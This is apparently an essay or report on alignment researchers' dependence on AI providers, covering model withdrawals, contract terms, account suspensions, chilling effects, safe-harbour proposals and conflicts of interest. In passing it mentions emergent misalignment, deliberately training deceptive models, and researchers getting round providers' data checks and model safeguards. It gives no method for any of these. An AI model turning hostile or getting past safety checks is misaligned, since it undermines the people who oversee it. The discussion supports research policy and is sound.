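It is unclear whether GPT-4o can still be fine-tuned through a company other than Microsoft. In *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, a developer posted a list of models that marks one GPT-4o snapshot as tunable, but Microsoft had advertised that it would be the only company offering GPT-4o fine-tuning from April. The scholar could find out by submitting a small training file.

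On September 15 the scholar can reasonably expect GPT-4.1 to remain available throughout the fellowship. OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date, and even if it gave notice that day, under its policy the model would keep running until mid-March, a month after the fellowship ends. Four weeks later OpenAI announces the January shutdown. The scholar now has twelve weeks left to train models and will have no tuned model to query during the last month of the fellowship. If referees ask for another test in the spring, the scholar will have to answer from saved output.

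Saving a model's output is cheap. At OpenAI's 2024 price of $15 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens from each of fifteen tuned models would cost $450. But researchers can only save answers to questions someone has already thought of. For example, Jan Betley's question to the insecure-code model about human values was not part of the original plan.

OpenAI applied its cut-offs to organisations rather than individuals. A scholar whose mentor belonged to an organisation with an active account could presumably train models through that account until January, while an equally able newcomer without such a connection could not. The service had made research easier for newcomers, but in its last eight months it was open only to organisations that already used it.

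### Three days' notice for Codex

OpenAI's most sudden withdrawal came in March 2023, when it announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex that Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, but researchers also used it for many other purposes. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, points out that the model had been in a free trial phase for more than a year, so OpenAI was giving up no revenue. He still thought the withdrawal was a major strategic mistake, because it damaged developers' confidence in the company just as competitors were improving.

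In the AI Snake Oil post *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to count the papers affected by the withdrawal of Codex. They searched the abstracts of computer-science preprints written after August 2021 for "Codex" and found 96 papers. They considered this an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. The figure could also overstate the effect, because a paper that names Codex in its abstract may use it for only one comparison among several. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote of hundreds of papers that nobody could reproduce, which is more than their search supports.

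Their argument about what those papers lost does not depend on an exact number. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which performed worse than Codex in some settings. If a researcher repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 and gets a different result, the cause could be the change of model or an error in the original paper, and the researcher cannot tell which.

After the criticism, OpenAI offered to let researchers keep using Codex if they filled in a form and the company approved them. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that it promised access only "for a limited period of time". *Deprecations* lists the main Codex model a second time, with a shutdown date of January 4, 2024, which suggests that approved researchers kept access for about nine months.

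The episode shows that researchers have some influence over a provider when many of them complain at once, which is close to the combining of weaker parties that Emerson described. But the concession meant that researchers needed OpenAI's permission to use a service that had been open to anyone, and it only delayed the loss of access. OpenAI's notices for the 2026 closure list no exception for researchers.

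### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A provider's promise of notice is no protection if a government orders it to suspend access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a limited group of organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

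Anthropic could not tell which of its users were citizens, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop Fable from searching for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks attempts to bypass the safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

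Alignment research probably lost little in those nineteen days. Fable was too new for anyone to have built a project on it, outsiders could not fine-tune it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the same order against a two-year-old model would have stopped every project that used it, with less than a day's notice.

Some early tests may also have become impossible to repeat exactly. A researcher who tried to get past Fable's safeguards on June 10 was testing a different system from the one that came back on July 1, even if the underlying model was the same.

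An order that Anthropic could have enforced person by person might have been worse for research teams. Many alignment papers have authors in several countries, so some researchers would have kept access to the model while their co-authors lost it. Universities with domestic and foreign students in the same laboratory would have had to decide who could run which experiment.

Governments can also delay access to new models. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and released it to ordinary API customers on July 9. A two-week delay does little harm to research. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

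### What researchers did when platforms closed

Nobody has surveyed alignment researchers about projects they abandoned when a model was withdrawn. The closest evidence comes from social media research, a field that had relied on free data from two companies.

Twitter used to let approved academics collect up to ten million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access, and its new plans cost up to $42,000 a month. That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends researchers' access to platforms, surveyed researchers at Reuters' request. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, although some could no longer collect new data.

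About a fifth of the 151 projects had ended, and roughly two thirds had been disrupted in some way. These shares may be too high for the field as a whole, because people who had lost a project had more reason to answer.

In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave five months' notice and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, to academics and nonprofit researchers who applied. As with Codex, the replacement excluded many former users, including most newsrooms.

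Someone who studies how rumours spread on Twitter needs Twitter, and only 27 of the projects in the survey switched to another platform. Alignment researchers can switch models more easily if they are testing a general claim about language models, but testing a claim about GPT-4.1 requires GPT-4.1. However, a researcher who had already downloaded a set of tweets could go on analysing it in new ways, while one who used a hosted model has only the answers it gave before it was withdrawn.

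### Notice, running costs and the age of the models

One reasonable reply that providers have to complaints about withdrawal is that they now give ample warning. OpenAI's practice has improved much since Codex. In 2023, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, it maintained snapshots for only three months, whereas the GPT-4o snapshot that researchers trained will have lasted from August 2024 to January 2027. Six months' notice is enough to finish most experiments already under way and save the output.

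Notice of a withdrawal is less useful after publication, when other groups want to check a result. The paper by Betley and colleagues took about a year to get from its first public version to *Nature*, longer than any notice period OpenAI promises. Customers also cannot rely on that promise, since OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Six months' notice for a tuned model is less useful once the customer has no model left to retrain.

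Running costs are a stronger reason to withdraw a model. A model that nobody queries still occupies processors if the provider keeps it ready to answer. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's size, but Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough idea of the expense. At the rental rate assumed earlier, the two machines it needs would cost about $420,000 a year. A company is unlikely to spend that much so that a few groups can rerun experiments that cost them $135 each.

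A provider could store an old model's weights and load them for one week each quarter instead of running the model all year. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, the processors would cost about $32,000 a year, and the provider would also have to keep old software usable. Researchers could collect their questions and submit them together. OpenAI already says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so continued access is technically possible. But capacity reserved for one customer is unlikely to suit a five-person project, and customers have to ask the sales team for it.

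The last reply is that old models stop mattering. GPT-4o was far behind the best models by the end of 2026, and a safety problem that exists only in GPT-4o will soon affect almost nobody. This is a good argument against keeping every snapshot forever. It is weaker for models used in well-known studies, because people still cite the findings as evidence about AI systems in general and may later have reason to doubt them. Researchers who devise a new test also need to run it on old models to see how results have changed over time.

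If old models do stop mattering, researchers most need the ability to train new ones. OpenAI's customers lost that ability in August 2025, and longer notice or cheaper storage for GPT-4o would not restore it.

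## Changes in terms and decisions about individual accounts

Researchers can also lose access to a model that is still on sale. A provider may change its terms for every customer, for instance by raising the price or asking for identity documents, or it may suspend one customer's account. A suspended group cannot repeat its own experiments but other groups still can, whereas nobody outside the company can repeat them once a model is withdrawn.

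Such losses are harder to count than model withdrawals. OpenAI announces a model's retirement on a public page, but outsiders usually learn of a suspended account only if its owner tells them.

### Conditions that can change

Price is probably the least worrying condition for most supervised experiments. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, a new price takes effect 14 days after the company posts it. If OpenAI had doubled its training price for GPT-4o, the fifteen insecure-code jobs described earlier would have cost $1,350 instead of $675. Price increases matter more for reinforcement fine-tuning. Twenty jobs of four billable hours each cost $8,000 at OpenAI's rate for o4-mini, so doubling that rate could end a small group's project.

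Identity checks can exclude people who are able to pay. In 2025, OpenAI required verification for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, and somebody on the account had to upload photographs of an identity document and of their own face. At least one alignment researcher passed immediately. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions to its identity checks, and OpenAI may deactivate an account for failure to complete one. In a 2025 forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained of being refused without a reason after passing the document check, though a single complaint does not show how often this happens.

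Providers also decide which countries and institutions are eligible. *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a forum summary of the May 2025 terms, describes the restriction to supported countries as new to the business contract. Anthropic keeps its list of supported regions in a separate policy. An international research team can therefore lose a member's access when a provider changes its list. Eligibility can also depend on a customer's standing with a government. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to customers that *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) describes as Trump-approved.

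Data retention matters most to groups that handle confidential material. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI might limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers who use no-retention settings, because the company can see less of what they do. A group that has promised participants that no company will store their answers might have to choose between keeping that promise and using the model it wants.

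A model's name can also come to refer to something different. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI documents GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by requesting a dated snapshot, but the filters around the model can still change.

A provider's filters can depend on who is asking. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives approved cybersecurity workers models with fewer refusals. Two accounts can send the same prompt to the same model and get different answers because only one has Daybreak switched on. OpenAI may also pass a risky request to a fallback model. A paper on refusal rates therefore needs to report the account's permissions as well as the model's name.

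### What the contracts allow

The table below compares OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as they stood in November 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New prices | 14 days after posting | 30 days after posting, or sooner if Anthropic notifies the customer |
| Other changes | Email notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | New terms apply 30 days after posting or notice, or at once if the law changes |
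| Grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a breach of the contract or policies, or a security emergency | A reasonable belief that the customer has broken the rules; also security risks, legal bars and a material rise in costs |
| Grounds for ending the contract | Mainly a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days | Any reason, with 30 days' notice |
| Competing models | No use of outputs "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products | No use of the service "to train competing AI models" |

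Customers have little protection against changes they dislike. If OpenAI makes a service materially worse, the customer has five business days to cancel the contract. Cancelling helps a business that can move to a competitor, but it does not help a group studying GPT-4.1. The right to cancel also does not apply to beta features. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, override the main agreement where they conflict and contain no promise that a beta service will stay available.

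OpenAI's rules on suspension became stricter in 2025. The earlier contract, the *Business Terms*, allowed OpenAI to suspend a customer only for "repeated or material" policy violations, and committed the company to making reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the problem first. The 2025 agreement allows suspension for any violation, and without prior notice where reasonably necessary. OpenAI agrees to make reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem.

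A group whose account is suspended by mistake could recover very little money. OpenAI generally limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses. A group that spent $675 on training could claim at most $675, even if the suspension wasted six months of somebody's salary. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, but only within limits. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI coding tool SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of November 12. This gave 76 days' notice, which the company said was the longest the contract provided. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

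OpenAI cited its experience with Elon Musk's other companies and did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. Cursor had less than three months to adjust, although it had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. A university group on standard terms has no such contract, but it also gives the provider less reason to worry.

### Experiments that resemble violations

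Alignment researchers sometimes have to produce the behaviour that a provider's rules are meant to prevent. For example, they may train a model to deceive users and then test whether further training removes the deception. Providers also screen training data, so some of these experiments fail before the provider decides anything about the account.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", a restriction not listed in the earlier contract. The insecure-code experiment shows how hard this rule is to apply. Jan Betley removed suspicious-looking examples from the rejected training file, which could be described as either complying with OpenAI's automatic check or getting around it. OpenAI itself later studied emergent misalignment, which suggests that it did not regard the experiment as a violation, but a student planning something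 similar could not have known that in advance.

Testing the finished model could also put the customer's account at risk. OpenAI closes accounts on grounds that include violence, self-harm and deceptive behaviour. A misaligned model may recommend violence in reply to a harmless question, and an automatic monitor that checks only the answer could count it against the customer.

The ban on reverse engineering may cover a different kind of study, such as an attempt to find out which fine-tuning method OpenAI uses. OpenAI's earlier contract prohibited attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. A careful study of this kind might well have broken that rule without endangering anyone.

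Both companies' rules on competing models are aimed mainly at distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. In September 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Security* page that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Its earlier contract made an exception for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models, which would cover an experiment that passes number sequences from one GPT model to another. The exception would apparently not cover the work of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to write some of the data on which they trained open-weight models.

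It is hard to see a Qwen model that recommends reckless sports as a competitor to ChatGPT. Alignment research that succeeds in making models better could come closer to breaking the rule. If a group used GPT's answers to make an open-weight model more honest and then released it, people might use that model instead of OpenAI's.

### Why uncertainty discourages research

A chilling effect occurs when researchers avoid a lawful study because they cannot tell what it will cost them. Suppose the study is worth B to a researcher, the chance that it leads to the loss of the account is p, and the other work that needs the account is worth L. The researcher has reason to avoid the study if

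pL > B.

If the account supports four other projects, each worth as much as the new study, the study is not worth running when the chance of losing the account is above 25%. For a laboratory with twenty such projects, the threshold is 5%. Large organisations may therefore be more cautious than individuals, although they are better placed to ask the provider for permission.

The researcher has to guess p, because a broad rule makes almost any experiment a possible breach and experience of how the company enforces it is mostly private. OpenAI has also increased L by closing its fine-tuning service to new users, since a group that loses an eligible account cannot replace it by opening another.

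Most of the evidence that this happens comes from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Its 23 authors drew on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They reported that some researchers waited to see what others could do without being penalized before starting their own work, or chose milder attacks to study. Others shared their findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce.

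They also knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney. They described few of the cases in detail, to protect the researchers' anonymity. In one, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist who was investigating whether its model copied films and other protected work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

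The suspensions show that the fear has some basis, but not how common the effect is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided against safety research, who may have been the most discouraged. But the people they spoke to were colleagues of authors campaigning for a change in policy, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax".

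Most of these examples concern attacks on released models, not fine-tuning. Fine-tuning carries similar risks for an account, but no survey has asked alignment researchers whether they dropped a training experiment for this reason. Longpre and colleagues noticed that red teaming was concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking an account. Fear of suspension may have led some researchers to use open-weight models, though low cost and access to the weights would have had the same effect.

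### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, a company could otherwise try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against getting around technical protections. OpenAI made a similar accusation in its dispute with the *New York Times*, arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

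The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had suspended wrongly. It would also promise not to restrict a study because the results might be against its interests.

In exchange, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or looking at other people's data. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection. A criminal would therefore gain little by claiming to be a researcher, since the company could still examine what the person had done.

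A company still has to distinguish researchers from attackers, often before it knows what they will do with the model's answers. Longpre and colleagues propose handing part of this job to universities or nonprofits. Each institution would approve its own researchers, and the company could trace their queries through the institution's access keys and hold the institution responsible for misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies could choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

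The proposal fits some alignment experiments better than others. It suits a researcher who finds a way to remove GPT-4o's safeguards, since they have a flaw to report and can wait 90 days before publishing. But training a deceptive model to see how deception spreads does not necessarily reveal a flaw in OpenAI's product. For that study, the researcher needs permission to create a badly behaved model, which rules for reporting vulnerabilities do not obviously give.

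OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. The scope became no clearer in 2025, when OpenAI added the ban on bypassing safety mitigations to its contract. It is uncertain whether any other major developer has since adopted the proposal. Vetted access has been the more visible development. It protects people the company has approved in advance, whereas a safe harbour would protect anyone who behaves properly.

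### The Daybreak verification error

OpenAI launched its vetted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. The company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions had obstructed legitimate work, and offered more permissive access to people who verified their identity.

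By April OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with two levels of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the lower level, Daybreak Blue, offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails.

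On August 19, some approved users found that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had passed verification eight days earlier, and another that they had used the programme for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, who would have to verify their identity again.

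The second verification failed for some of them. One user wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the technical issue and recommended reapplying, but that the new check found the account ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user failed three times, and the system would not allow a fourth attempt.

On its support page, OpenAI apologises for the disruption and writes, "This was our error". It also warns that reapplying does not guarantee restored access, and that support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

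The error may have been that OpenAI's system approved people who did not qualify. This is consistent with the page, according to which the company corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. In that case, removing access could have been reasonable, but the users could not find out whether the original approval or the later rejection was the mistake.

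The thread shows that an approved user who had changed nothing could lose access and have no way to learn why. It cannot show what share of the affected users stayed locked out, because people who regained access without trouble had little reason to post. The affected users also seem to have been security workers, not alignment researchers.

The conditions also changed for users who had kept their access. By October 1, individuals needed a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key to stay in the programme. The key is a modest requirement, but Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, even to researchers who have one.

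### Does misuse justify decisions without reasons?

Providers have good reasons to control access. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, whose users were trying to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI identified the link partly because the users posted evidence of their work on Telegram. More careful criminals would be harder to distinguish from security researchers.

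A provider also has to write rules for users it does not know. It cannot assume that someone who uploads thousands of examples of dangerous advice is studying misalignment, and a general exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. Vetting can increase access as well as restrict it. Without Daybreak, OpenAI would probably have kept the same guardrails for everyone, so the programme may leave researchers as a group better off even if it wrongly rejects some applicants.

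These arguments justify checks and quick suspensions. They are less persuasive as a defence of decisions that nobody will explain or review, because a check on a mostly honest population can reject many more honest people than criminals. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. A check that catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 3% of the others will turn away

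0.9 × 100 = 90 malicious applicants and 0.03 × 9,900 = 297 honest ones.

About 77% of the people the check rejects would then be honest. The figures are invented and the real error rates are unknown, but when malicious applicants are rare, most of the people rejected can be honest even if the check is not particularly bad.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping secret how a check works, because telling applicants exactly which signal led to a rejection would show forgers what to change. But it could name the general reason, such as an unreadable document or an unsupported region, without revealing much about its methods. A reviewer could also correct mistakes by looking at the full evidence without showing it to the applicant.

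When OpenAI closes an account because it suspects the customer of breaking its rules, the customer can appeal through a link in the notice or a public form, and the company promises that a team will review the request. Someone who fails Daybreak's identity check has less recourse, because support staff cannot override the result. These appeals may not succeed often, but they make it hard to argue that reviewing individual decisions is impossible.

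Reviews take staff time, and a provider that admits thousands of people cannot investigate each refusal at length. It could give priority to customers who lose access, since they have more at stake than new applicants and reviewers can examine their record of use.

For alignment experiments, approval before training starts would be even more useful. A group could submit a short plan naming the model, the kind of harmful data and the people who will query the trained model, and the provider could approve it in writing. If a monitor later flagged the account, staff could compare its activity with the plan before suspending it. This would remove much of the uncertainty behind the chilling effect, but it would also let the provider refuse studies likely to embarrass it, so someone outside the company would need to review refusals.

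## Conflicts of interest when the provider is also the subject

A provider can influence a study without refusing it. Researchers may be less critical of a company that supplies their model, credits or mentor, even if nobody at the company asks them to be. They can have a conflict of interest even if it doesn't affect their work.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The distinction between primary and secondary interests comes from medical ethics. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest follows from the person's professional duties, such as protecting a patient's health for a doctor or giving an accurate account of how a model behaves for an alignment researcher. The secondary interest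 is usually legitimate and sometimes necessary for the work, since researchers need salaries and computing time.

By this definition, a conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation. A researcher can have one and still judge well, so having a conflict does not prove bias. Researchers also cannot remove a conflict by being honest, because readers cannot see their motives. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore regulate the situation by requiring people to disclose or avoid it.

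Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on money. Thompson attributes this to financial gain being more objective than other secondary interests, though no more harmful. Many ties between providers and alignment researchers are not payments, so rules about money can easily miss them.

### The roles one company can hold

The same company can supply the model a research group uses, be the subject of the group's study, donate credits to the group, mentor its junior members, hire them afterwards and publish competing papers. Each role could sway a different judgement.

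| Company's role | Judgement it could sway |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Whether to run an experiment that might cost the group its account |
| Subject of the study | How to word a result that could damage the company's product |
| Donor of credits | Which company's model to study, and how much prominence to give its failures |
| Mentor | Which question to ask, and when a result is ready to publish |
| Future employer | Whether to criticise the company in public |
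| Author of rival papers | Whether to share unfinished work with the company's staff, or rush to publish before they do |

A provider's conflict of interest depends more on which roles it combines than on how many it has. If OpenAI donated credits that a research group used to grade a Qwen model's answers, OpenAI would have little stake in the result. The conflict would be clearer if the group used the credits to find faults in OpenAI's own GPT-4.1.

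A conflict of interest can also bias research against the company under study. A researcher whose mentor works at Anthropic might have a reason to look harder for faults in OpenAI's models than in Claude, and anyone competing with a company's scientists has a reason to overstate a result.

### OpenAI's credits and the *Nature* paper

OpenAI is both donor and subject in the *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues. They thank the company for compute credits from its Researcher Access Program and declare no competing interests.

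The paper acknowledges the gift of credits a few lines above its competing interests declaration. It also thanks Open Philanthropy for a grant and an audience at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, for feedback. Whether the credits should also have been listed as a competing interest is debatable.

Disclosure rules differ in how they treat gifts in kind. The form that many medical journals use covers equipment, materials and services as well as money, so authors would need to list compute credits on it. A rule that covered only payments, shareholdings and jobs would let authors leave them out. OpenAI publishes its prices, which makes credits easier to value than most gifts, but the paper does not give the amount.

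There is good evidence against suppression in this case. The group published the finding, first as a preprint and then in one of the world's best-known journals, even though it embarrassed the donor. OpenAI's own researchers then extended the work. Betley and colleagues report in their article that OpenAI found the same effect in a version of o3-mini, another of its models.

But a published paper is poor evidence about unpublished ones, and this one shows only how a single group behaved. That group had a striking result and a grant from elsewhere, so it could have risked annoying OpenAI. A doctoral student with a modest result and no other source of credits would be in a weaker position.

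A fuller declaration probably would not have helped much. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* summarises research in which disclosure made matters worse. Advisers who had revealed a conflict felt free to give more biased advice because they had warned their clients, and the clients felt pressure to satisfy the interest they now knew about. That pressure probably does not apply to readers of *Nature*, who have no reason to please OpenAI. Ethical Systems also points out that disclosure is popular partly because it is cheap and requires little real change. A fuller declaration would not have changed who decides on the group's next application for credits.

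### The argument that dependence distorts findings

The argument for harm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider can affect a researcher's access.
2. The provider has a stake in what the researcher reports.
3. Researchers know this.
4. Some researchers therefore soften, delay or avoid findings that would hurt the provider.

Providers can affect access to their closed models, which can create a conflict of interest for researchers who study them. Researchers who use only downloaded models do not have this conflict unless they want something else from the company, such as a job.

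Providers also have competing interests in the findings. A report that GPT-4o can turn hostile after a little training might worry customers and regulators. But OpenAI might still prefer to learn of the problem from academics than from an accident, and its own researchers found emergent misalignment a productive subject. Safety staff and sales staff at the same company may want different things, and outside researchers deal mostly with the safety staff.

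Researchers presumably know both of these facts. But the conclusion follows only if some of them also expect a penalty that outweighs the reward for publishing. The reward can be considerable, because a surprising failure in a famous model attracts attention and may help a career. A company that visibly punished the researchers would also attract bad publicity. The conclusion is more plausible for people with more to lose, such as a fellow who hopes for a job at the company or a group whose project depends on its credits.

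The closest evidence in AI research comes from Longpre and colleagues, who reported that researchers feared suspension. This supports the claim that some researchers avoid certain studies, but those researchers were worried about breaking a rule, not about displeasing the company with an accurate result.

Self-censorship over findings would be harder to document. The evidence would have to be an early draft, an email or an admission. A researcher who drops an idea before starting leaves no record. A researcher who replaces "deceptive" with "inconsistent" can explain that referees often ask for cautious wording, and may sincerely believe that was the only reason.

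Counting papers would also reveal little about self-censorship. Suppose 100 projects produce 40 unfavourable findings and researchers shelve five of them. Readers would then see 35 unfavourable findings in 95 papers, or 37% instead of 40%, and nobody could recognise 37% as too low without already knowing the true rate. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that self-censorship is rare, and it shouldn't be taken as a sign that the practice is common.

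### Industry-sponsored drug trials

In medicine, many studies test similar drugs with funding from different sources, so reviewers can compare the results by sponsor without having to establish anyone's motives.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The journal version describes searches of several databases up to 2015. According to TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for openness in medical research, the 75 papers included cohort studies, systematic reviews and meta-analyses.

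Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than studies with other sponsors to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 50% of studies with other sponsors had favourable results, this ratio would imply about 64% for industry-sponsored ones.

The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), but this estimate comes from only six papers.

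Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for bias in a study's methods could not explain the industry effect. A sponsor can influence a study in ways that these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and choose which results to report. For instance, a company might compare its new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's in an otherwise well-run trial.

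Companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would explain some of the difference the review found even if the research were not distorted. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers examined the size of drugs' measured effects, but the reviewers could not combine them because the papers reported their data in different ways. The review is therefore better evidence that sponsored studies come out favourably more often than it is of how much they exaggerate drugs' effects.

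A provider that studies its own model is in a similar position to a drug company that runs its own trial. When OpenAI investigates GPT-4o, for example, it chooses the question, holds the data and decides whether to publish. The comparison is much weaker for the study by Betley and colleagues, who received credits from OpenAI but designed, analysed and published the work themselves.

The figure of 1.27 cannot carry over to either kind of alignment study. In a drug trial, a favourable result means that the drug works, which both the sponsor and the investigators usually hope for. Alignment researchers, however, often build their reputations on finding failures, which counteracts any wish to please a provider.

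A careful, reproducible alignment paper may still answer a question that someone chose because the answer was unlikely to hurt the provider. Referees who check only the experiments would not notice this selection.

Replication is also a weaker safeguard for closed models than in medicine. Another team can usually buy an approved drug and run its own trial, but nobody outside OpenAI will be able to run their own experiments on a fine-tuned GPT-4o after January 2027.

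### Meta's 2020 election studies

Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. Meta was both the subject of the research and the only possible source of the data. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger counts 17 academics who worked with the company. The experiments changed what participants saw in their feeds or whether they saw reshared posts.

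Meta took some steps to protect the academics' independence. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company did not pay them and they did not answer to it. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project throughout. He wrote in a commentary in *Science* that the changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarisation during the election, and that removing reshared posts had lowered people's political knowledge.

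Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he said the project was not a model for future work between companies and universities. An interview in Tech Policy Press quotes him as saying it had "independence by permission from Meta". The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Meta mostly kept its promises to the academics, but Wagner objected that they needed those promises at all.

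Meta also had some influence over the order of the work. Its researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show only small effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner suggests in *Does social media polarize voters?* (University of Wisconsin-Madison) that this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and weaken the case for regulation. Finishing those papers first could do this without anyone changing a result.

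Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, then wrote publicly that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. According to a second article in Tech Policy Press, the academics who produced the studies disagreed with the company's interpretation.

Hosted fine-tuning gave researchers more freedom than this. OpenAI did not choose Betley and colleagues' research question or publication date, and its ordinary customers could publish a paper without showing the company a draft. These researchers depended on OpenAI's permission only in the broader sense that it could close the service, as it later did. Munger's complaint that social media platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate experiments on them also applies to closed models.

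The Meta project is a closer match for alignment research done inside a provider, where outsiders need the company's consent for most of what they see. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded such arrangements in 2026.

### Fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI

In a provider-run fellowship, the company is the donor, the mentor and a possible employer. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025. Each fellow works for four months and receives about $15,000 a month for computing. The total of $60,000 is almost ninety times the cost of the fifteen insecure-code jobs.

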